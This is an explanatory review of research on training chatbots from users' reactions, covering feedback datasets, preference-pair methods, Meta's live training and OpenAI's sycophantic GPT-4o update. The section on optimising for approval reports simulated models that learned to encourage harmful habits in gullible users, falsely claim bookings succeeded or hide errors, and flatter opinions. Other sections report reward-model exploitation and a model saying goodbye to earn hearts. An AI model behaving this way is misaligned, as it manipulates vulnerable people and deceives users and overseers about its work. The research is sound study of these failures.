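Looking ahead still multiplies the text a model must generate. A round with 20,000 prompts and four replies to each produces 80,000 replies. Simulating three two-turn continuations of each reply adds 960,000 messages, half of them from the simulated user.

Human judgements of whole conversations cost even more. Conversations in the CollabLLM study took 28 minutes and cost $10 each on average, so holding two conversations to compare them takes almost an hour. Reading two transcripts is quicker, but the reader has to guess what the user wanted. The time and expense help explain why people still usually judge single replies, including in Meta's work on a live chatbot. In a live product, the user's next message is an inexpensive source of information about what follows a reply.

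## Can users' own reactions replace annotators' preferences?

When a user answers a chatbot's reply with "no, shorter", the developer gets a free judgement of that reply. Live chatbots receive huge numbers of such messages, and several teams have used logged conversations to train new models. Users' reactions contain information that annotators and AI judges often lack, but they are patchy and hard to interpret. The methods that work best still need another model to find the useful reactions or filter the resulting data, so users' reactions supplement annotators' preferences more than they replace them. Training directly for users' approval is also risky, because in simulations models learned to manipulate the people who were easiest to please.

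Most of this research uses two public collections of about a million conversations each. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors are testing models rather than doing everyday tasks.

### From a follow-up message to training data

Suppose a user asks what a mortgage is, gets six paragraphs and replies "no, shorter". A developer can use that message in several ways.

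| Form | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|
| Binary label | Marks the six-paragraph reply as bad |
| Rewritten response | Trains the model to give a two-sentence answer to the original question |
| Preference pair | Prefers the two-sentence answer to the six-paragraph one |
| User profile | Notes that this user likes short answers, and scores new responses accordingly |

A binary label suits KTO but discards the request for brevity. The other forms keep it, but they need a language model to interpret the message. For example, *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses one prompt to have a model turn a user's replies into rules that state what to do, ignoring small talk and new questions. It uses another to have a model revise the original answer to follow a rule.

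The harder problem is deciding whether a message is feedback at all. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that a follow-up may move the task forward instead of criticising the reply, and that a user's goals can change. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages into types. One message in the category "re-attempts with feedback" is "i said 2000 + word", a clear complaint about an essay. In another, a user who had asked about the cultural significance of wearing a hood in a fictional world asks how different social classes there see it. That user may have been happy with the first answer, and treating that answer as rejected would penalise the model for not addressing a question the user had not yet asked.

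Automatic detection of user feedback also makes many mistakes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini's labels with hand labels for whole conversations. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### How often users react, and who stays silent

Estimates of how often users give feedback depend on how each study defines it. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, about 36% of follow-up messages retried a request with some feedback, 7% repeated it without adding anything, and fewer than 2% expressed praise or satisfaction. Retries with feedback made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to check messages against 18 criteria, such as gratitude, factual errors and requests for revision, and found feedback in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn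 conversations. Liu and colleagues counted any rephrasing or request for missing information, and found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages.

Users complain much more often than they praise. Shi and colleagues counted 27,711 messages that expressed dissatisfaction and 8,186 that expressed satisfaction, probably because satisfied users often leave without commenting. Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests.

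Detailed feedback is rarer still. To find out why, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks. They identified four barriers:

- **Common ground:** the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts a new chat or finishes the task alone.
- **Verifiability:** the chatbot invents facts, but checking them takes effort, so users under time pressure skip it.
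- **Communication:** the chatbot rarely asks what the user meant, and users struggle to put the problem into words.
- **Informativeness:** the chatbot does too much or too little, and users respond with minimal corrections.

Some less experienced users did not know they could give feedback. In a second study, 20 people completed tasks with ChatGPT and with an interface designed to lower these barriers. They gave more frequent and better feedback with the new interface, so the quality of this signal depends partly on the product's design.

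These findings make silence hard to interpret. A user who says nothing may be satisfied, may have given up, or may have missed an error. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from people who write nothing. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers reading responses to 1,336 questions, and used webcams to track where the workers looked. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Most ordinary users would probably not agree to eye tracking, but mouse movements are easier to collect.

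### Building pairs from complaints

Shi and colleagues built 20,281 preference pairs from WildChat. In each pair, the rejected response was a ChatGPT reply that the user had criticised. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, then wrote the preferred response with that summary in its instructions. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to keep the response safe, because some users want harmful content.

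In a second version, the model under training wrote both responses, but saw the summary only when writing the preferred one. Smaller models followed these summaries poorly. Only about half of their preferred responses matched the user's wishes better than the rejected ones, compared with over 70% for GPT-4. Shi and colleagues therefore removed the pairs in which the preferred response was not the better match.

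WildFeedback trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on its data with SFT and then DPO, and compared them with versions trained on new responses to UltraFeedback prompts. When the models generated their own training responses, the WildFeedback versions scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled, as throughout this section) and 1.4 to 6.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. When GPT-4 generated the responses, the differences on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from −1.2 to 2.4 points.

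The comparison does not isolate the value of user feedback, because the prompts also differed. In the UltraFeedback version with the models' own responses, the rejected response was also picked at random from those the judge had not chosen. Earlier experiments had found this less effective than using the worst response.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used the same complaints without asking a stronger model to write the preferred responses. Their method works as follows:

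1. Warm up the model with DPO on 491 conversations in which a user first complained and was then satisfied with a revised reply.
2. Take the criticised ChatGPT replies as the rejected responses and keep them fixed.
3. For each one, show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, and ask it for a better reply. This becomes the preferred response.
4. Run one pass of DPO, then repeat from step 3 with the updated model.

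Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other ways of using the data. SPIN, an earlier method, uses replies that satisfied users as the preferred responses and the model's own responses as the rejected ones. In their version of iterative DPO, the current model generates both responses but is given the user's complaint only when generating the preferred one. The table gives scores after two rounds for Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. WildBench is a benchmark of difficult requests from real users.

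| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Warm-up only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1% | 45.8% |
| SPIN, 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 44.0 | 29.0% | 30.9% |
| Iterative DPO, 4,000 examples | 48.9 | 56.6 | 40.1% | 47.3% |
| DRIFT, 4,000 examples | 51.1 | 57.6 | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Iterative DPO, 11,000 examples | 46.2 | 51.4 | 37.1% | 37.9% |
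| DRIFT, 11,000 examples | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7% | 44.9% |

DRIFT had the best WildBench scores, about 3 points above the starting models. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored close to the warm-up model, and with 4,000 examples the larger model did better with iterative DPO than with DRIFT.

Wang and colleagues attribute DRIFT's success to users' real complaints and to a gap between preferred and rejected responses that does not shrink over rounds. Delta learning suggests a simpler explanation. The rejected replies came from 2023 ChatGPT models, while the preferred ones came from newer Qwen models, which may write better replies whether or not anyone complained. This would also explain why SPIN did so badly, since it trained the newer model to prefer ChatGPT's older replies to its own. Repeating the training with random ChatGPT replies as the rejected ones, instead of replies users criticised, would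 show how much the complaints contribute.

### Does it help to use what the user said?

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on replies revised in line with the user's follow-up message. They first replaced ChatGPT's logged replies with new ones by Llama, so a user's complaint did not always fit the new reply. Llama then used the follow-up to revise each new reply, and the revision became the preferred response. They also summarised each user's past messages as a short list of preferences, the "persona", and included it in the prompt during DPO.

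A comparison model was trained on responses that Llama rewrote from scratch, without access to the earlier reply or the follow-up. An AI judge, given each user's persona, compared the trained models' responses with ChatGPT's originals on conversations from 100 users.

| Training | Win rate, judge knows the user | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
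| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewrites guided by the user | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2% |

Users' guidance added 5.7 points when the judge was given the user's preferences, but only about a point or less on the standard benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from training on rewrites of any kind. Variety among users also helped, since data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from 10.

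Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison but reached a less favourable conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, either from scratch or after being shown the complaint. They fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these answers. They also trained on new answers to random requests, and used KTO to train on praised and criticised replies. The table shows the results for WildChat data.

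| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good-or-bad labels, KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

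Using the user's complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores, but WildBench scores were lower than when the complaint was ignored, by 4.6 points for Vicuna and 19.9 for Mistral. With LMSYS data, using the complaint improved MT-Bench only for Vicuna and again lowered WildBench scores for both models. The requests that drew complaints were not especially useful either, since answers to random requests worked at least as well on WildBench.

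Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already detailed and clear, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows these requests less closely. In the mortgage example, the model would learn to give a two-sentence answer to a question that never mentioned length. A reward model's scores for the LMSYS answers show the same problem. Answers that used the complaint beat answers written from scratch in 48% of comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint, but in only 19% when it was given just the original request.

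Of the three differences that help explain why Jin and colleagues had better results, filtering is probably the most important. They discarded rewrites that scored lower than the original on a reward model given the persona, and kept only pairs whose rejected response was long and reasonably good. Training added 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filtering and 2.5 points without it, so most of the benefit depended on using a reward model to select which reactions to train on.

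Jin and colleagues also trained on pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues only imitated the new answers. In Jin and colleagues' tests, imitating the preferred responses worked less well than preference training. Finally, the persona linked each change to the user's preferences. If a persona includes a preference for brevity, the model can learn to shorten answers for that user without doing so for everyone.

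The choice of benchmark accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Users' comments helped most when the judge was given information about what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues' Llama model, trained on GPT-4's responses, also did better under this condition. It won 50.8% of comparisons with its UltraFeedback counterpart when the judge received a checklist of the user's wishes, and 45.5% when it didn't. This evidence is partly circular, because GPT-4 wrote both the checklists and the summaries behind the training data. But a judge without such information can wrongly rate a response that suits the user as worse.

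### Corrections that AI judges miss

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that this kind of misjudgement hides the value of user feedback. The researchers had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's criticism, then checked whether each revision fixed the problem. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3 8B.

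A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, it preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3 8B, with ties counted as mistakes.

The researchers also planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by swapping cause and effect, so they knew exactly what was wrong. Feedback increased the share of errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred it 54.6% of the time. Even telling the model only that something was wrong raised the share fixed by about 3 percentage points in a smaller sample.

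Models seem to have trouble recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the correct one 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% of the time if it needed feedback. If this holds more widely, users can point out mistakes that self-judging would miss, and a reward-model filter like Jin and colleagues' may discard some of the most valuable corrections.

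The evidence from real conversations is weaker than that from planted errors. A human annotator agreed closely with the AI's verdicts on whether a revision had removed a planted error (a kappa of 0.81), but only slightly with its verdicts on real complaints (0.24). The researchers left out about half of the real feedback, which reflected one person's taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. They did not train a model on the revised answers.

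### When approval becomes the target

The studies so far learned from fixed logs, in which users had reacted to an older chatbot. In iterative training on live reactions, the model can also change how users react. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this process, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Each round had four steps:

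1. Sample starting situations from a collection of about 128,000 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. Let the current policy respond, while another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. Treat the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Train the policy on these labels with KTO.

They ran this in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
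|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

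Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one sample, the model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that a plan to sell medication from work was "clever". Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Complaints can be as misleading as praise. In the booking setting, simulated users marked the model down for admitting the error, so it learned to hide the error.

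In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, describing them in their profiles as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another version, where half the users were susceptible, it learned to identify them from a less obvious cue, their favourite colour.

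A developer might not notice that a model has learned to encourage only susceptible users, as an invented example shows. Suppose 98% of users rate sensible advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the susceptible 2% rate sensible advice 3 and encouragement 9. A model that always gives sensible advice averages 7.90, and one that always encourages averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02. This is just 0.12 higher than always giving sensible advice, and 98% of conversations look the same.

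Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, a subtler behaviour that the filter often missed. In therapy-style chats and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

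Standard tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy model much less harmful, which could give developers false confidence.

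The simulation shows that this behaviour can develop, but not how common it would be among real users. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took harmful advice had a good experience afterwards, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A language model told to play a gullible person may also be easier to please than any real one. Running the experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Their case depends on the 2% result, which requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies.

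Paid annotators can also reward flattery and hidden mistakes, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. A chatbot with memory stores details about its users, and can use the same details to personalise its help or to identify those who are easily influenced.

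## What happened when companies trained live chatbots on these signals?

Companies with live chatbots can test preference signals on real users. The few that have published detailed results train mostly on paid annotators' judgements and give users' reactions a smaller role. When Meta and OpenAI gave users' approval more weight, their chatbots got more approval, but Meta's became less helpful and OpenAI's began to flatter people. Live tests can also catch failures that offline scores miss. In one case, a new version of Meta's chatbot did much better on Meta's reward model, but users engaged with it less.

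### An early experiment with public users

In August 2022, Meta launched BlenderBot 3, an online chatbot with 175 billion parameters. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used these conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, which they describe in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*.

About 30% of participants tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Feedback was unreliable even in ordinary conversations. Crowdworkers rated 54% of the replies that these users had marked as nonsensical as good. A reward model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for one trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels. The test favours the second model because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers. But adding the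 users' ratings to the crowdworkers' labels raised accuracy only to 89.2%.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings worked better as training data for a reward model than as direct labels. Xu, Ju and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot with the CRINGE loss. Using the ratings directly raised the share of replies judged good by their main reward model from 83.3% to 85.1%, but lowered F1 from 16.5 to 15.2. When a reward model trained on the same ratings labelled all the logged replies, the share reached 89.5% and F1 rose to 16.8.

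For the full-sized chatbot, the researchers used a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, crowdworkers' labels and safety data. Over three rounds, the share of replies that crowdworkers rated good rose from 85.3% to 88.7%, then 90.9%, then 94.4%. Live users gave a thumbs up to 3.5% of the new model's replies, compared with 2.1% of the old model's.

The same method did not make the smaller version safer. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64% to 60%. Penalising unsafe replies often made the model incoherent, because it had few examples of what to say instead. The researchers solved this by training it to change the subject in unsafe conversations and penalising it for doing so in safe ones. This raised the share of safe replies above 99%.

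### How Meta trained its social chatbot

The most detailed account of live training comes from Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*. Their chatbot plays characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they trained it to be engaging more than to be knowledgeable. They built fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Each round after the launch had seven steps:

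1. Collect recent conversations, filter them for privacy and safety, and choose a varied sample. No character can supply more than 3% of it.
2. Have annotators compare two responses by how engaging they are. Some annotators read logged conversations, while others chat with the character themselves. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses.
3. Train reward models on the comparisons, and smaller models that predict users' reactions.
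4. Sample several responses to each recent prompt and keep the best one if its score passes a threshold. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on these responses and other data.
5. Run DPO on a small set of preference pairs.
6. Run online reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.
7. Test the candidates offline, then run a week-long A/B test against the current version, usually with 10% of traffic for each.

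The signals had different roles:

| Signal | Role in training |
|---|---|
| Annotators' comparisons | Main reward, used for reinforcement learning and for ranking sampled responses |
| User continues within 10 minutes, or gives a thumbs up | Extra scores for ranking sampled responses |
| "Love" reaction, thumbs down or written feedback | Tested but left out of the final method |
| Pairs about safety, image generation and general quality | DPO |

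Nie and colleagues mainly used annotators' comparisons because they could control which responses annotators judged and how, whereas user data remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They also filtered the comparisons by differences in response length and emoji count so that the reward model would not rely on either.

DPO had a much smaller role than in most of the experiments described so far. The team used it as a "small patch for urgent safety and style fixes", and used online reinforcement learning to optimise for engagement. The reinforcement learning stage trained only the last response in each conversation, because simulating how the conversation might continue would have been more complex.

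### Eight versions tested on users

The A/B tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a person used the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of use, such as the number of messages sent, among people who used it at all. The table shows how each measure changed from the previous version, with approximate 95% margins of error. It also shows how often the reward model rated the new version's responses higher, on prompts from real users and on prompts from internal testers.

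| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, users' prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
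| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both measures. Nie and colleagues count seven, but version 8's breadth fell by less than the margin of error.

Version 12 had the highest reward-model win rate on users' prompts, but depth fell and breadth did not change. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, as Tang and colleagues had seen in a controlled experiment. The researchers now aim to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%.

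The evidence for that limit is weak, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on users' prompts and had the two largest gains in breadth. A large gap between the two win rates may be a better warning. The gap was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. However, one failure is too few to establish either rule.

The problem would not have shown up on standard benchmarks. Between versions 11 and 12, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.2% to 85.1%, and the GSM8K score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%. The score on MBPP, a programming benchmark, fell further, from 66.6% to 59.2%, but the successful version 14 scored even lower, at 55.8%.

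The chatbot also became better at staying in character. An AI judge found that 26.6% of version 2's responses broke the character's instructions, compared with 5.8% of version 8's. Annotators had flagged such responses and rewritten them when neither option fitted the character. These corrections probably contributed to the improvement, although no test isolates their effect.

### Testing parts of the recipe

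Each version changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the table which changes helped. For example, version 9 introduced images on request, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth, equal to the version's whole gain. In version 10, the chatbot began sending images without being asked, which they describe as the main driver of engagement. Some of the progress therefore came from new features rather than better preference training.

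Two A/B tests each changed only one part of the training. In the first, the researchers trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with the older ones. The controlled studies of fresh data mostly varied the age of the responses, but here both models wrote new responses and only the prompts differed. A prompt includes the conversation so far, so recent prompts contain the current chatbot's habits and mistakes, which training can correct.

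The second test compared online DPO with GRPO, starting from the same model and data. GRPO raised breadth by 1.52% more. Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO learns more because it uses the scores of all sampled responses, while DPO uses only a pair. They switched to GRPO. They report no margin of error for this test, but in the tests of whole versions the margin for breadth ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 points, so the advantage may be small or uncertain.

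The team also had to change how it chose difficult prompts. It first chose prompts on which the chatbot's responses had low average scores from the reward model, but these scores are not comparable between prompts. Long conversations got lower scores, and this method selected four times too many role-play and romance prompts. The team instead chose prompts on which the scores of several responses varied most.

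In another experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it could not reward them. The average response still went from 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Such patterns can carry over and grow when each round takes its prompts from the previous version's conversations. The team now cleans the prompts as well as checking the reward model.

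### How quickly reward models go out of date

Nie and colleagues retrained their reward model as new batches of comparisons arrived. They tested the model on each new batch before adding that batch to the training data, and again after retraining. The table shows how often the model agreed with the annotators.

| New batch | Logged chats, before retraining | Logged chats, after | Annotators' own chats, before retraining | Annotators' own chats, after |
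|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The old reward model's accuracy was close to chance on new comparisons from annotators' own chats. Retraining improved accuracy by 12 to 17 points across both kinds of data. The December model was also slightly more accurate than the September model on September's logged chats, so retraining had not made it worse at predicting earlier preferences.

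This is the best evidence so far for retraining the reward model between rounds, because most of the controlled experiments kept it fixed. The researchers kept their annotation guidelines largely unchanged, so new instructions probably don't explain the drop. However, they measured only agreement with annotators and did not test how an outdated reward model affects a chatbot trained with it. Retraining also did not prevent version 12's failure.

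### How much do annotators need to agree?

Engagement is subjective, so Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample from user traffic. They trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, all labels including conflicting ones, and one random label per pair.

All three versions worked about equally well. The reward model's accuracy on pairs where all annotators agreed rose from 66.8% before training to between 70.6% and 71.0%. Its accuracy against one annotator's labels barely changed, from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%, so a team that tested only against single labels could have missed the improvement.

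Noisy labels hide improvements because they sometimes mark a correct choice as wrong. Suppose a reward model picks the better response in a fraction a of pairs, and a fraction e of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. Its measured accuracy is then

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 30% of the labels are wrong, raising true accuracy from 0.67 to 0.71 increases measured accuracy only from 0.568 to 0.584. Unanimous pairs are probably also easier to judge, so label noise may not explain the whole difference.

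For subjective qualities, it makes sense to collect several opinions on each test pair and one on each training pair. The training set of unanimous labels was smaller than the others, so a unanimous label may still be more useful than a single opinion. The researchers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

### Why a thumbs-up is hard to interpret

In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuations mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which chatbot version was better. They still decided against using these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

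Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs up to the final answer, so a model of their behaviour favours long answers over questions. They also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, which rewards flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions from the type of conversation alone. A user's mood from earlier turns also affects how they react to the latest one.

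MiniMax, a Chinese AI company with a role-play app called Talkie, also found users' raw reactions hard to use. Its paper *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes how the company pays annotators to act as users in the live app and records what they like, when they ask for a new response and how long they stay. It then corrects for differences between annotators and discards signals attached to poor writing. Models trained on unfiltered signals tended either to imitate extreme "clickbait" content or to produce bland, average responses.

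The company found that the model could overfit by the second pass through the data, so it stops training as soon as the model's responses become noticeably less varied. It publishes no figures for these experiments, so readers can't judge how much each step helps.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Another Meta team used people's reactions directly as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a response.

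They chose this signal by checking which first-day reactions predicted whether a user was still active in the second week. A 10-point increase in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-ups and 7% lower for thumbs-downs. These are correlations, so people who already liked the assistant may simply have given more hearts.

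Only about 0.1% of responses received a heart. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%. The reward model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained to earn hearts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted at 0.7 and 0.3.

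| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the A/B test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 extra hearts per million responses. The 9.7% increase is only just statistically significant. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

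As hearts increased, the assistant's helpfulness score fell by up to 16%. The assistant became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for example in reply to gibberish. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to end conversations. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

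Another experiment suggests that the problem with hearts lies more in what people use them for than in their binary form. Han and colleagues took pairs from a public dataset of helpful replies, kept one response from each and trained a reward model on good-or-bad labels alone. This model was only 3% less accurate at ranking responses than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data.

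### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

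An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval is added to the main reward with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. Any weight above 0.5 favours the flattering answer.

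The update passed OpenAI's offline tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), adds details from current and former employees. Engineers had tested several candidates, and this one stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return each day. According to the investigation, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This explanation is simpler than OpenAI's published account, which describes several interacting changes.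 Neither source reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the withdrawal, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the version the company restored was also too flattering. Users disagreed about whether this was a fault, and an average approval rate can hide such disagreement. Many complained about the April update, but others became attached to GPT-4o's warmth. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found its successor cold.

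### What a week of engagement data can measure

Live tests record how people respond to a chatbot they chose to use, but the result depends on what the company counts. Meta's measure of depth, for example, leaves out anyone who stops using the chatbot. Suppose 50 people each send ten messages a week and another 50 each send two, for an average of six. If a new version drives away half of the second group, the average among those who remain rises to 7.3, although the total falls from 600 messages to 550. Breadth would fall, so the two measures need to be read together.

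A short test can also underrate a better model. MiniMax found that long-term users often rejected a change in a familiar character's style, even when the company considered the new model better. Some switched back to the old version. The company eventually built a way to limit tests to characters that users had not met.

Longer-term measures are slower and riskier to collect, so companies look for substitutes. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, wanted to know how many new users would still be active after 30 days. Testing a bad model for that long could drive people away, so Chai measured average conversation length instead. MiniMax's later analysis suggests this is a weak substitute, because the number of turns predicted satisfaction less well than the time people spent in a session.

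### Engagement and benefit to the user

Even an accurate measure of engagement does not show whether a chatbot is good for people. In a study with MIT, OpenAI found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes. *SAGE* (2026) cites the opposite pattern for Ash, a mental health chatbot whose more engaged users had greater improvement in depression symptoms. Both findings are correlations, so heavy use may affect people's health, but their health may also affect how much they use a chatbot.

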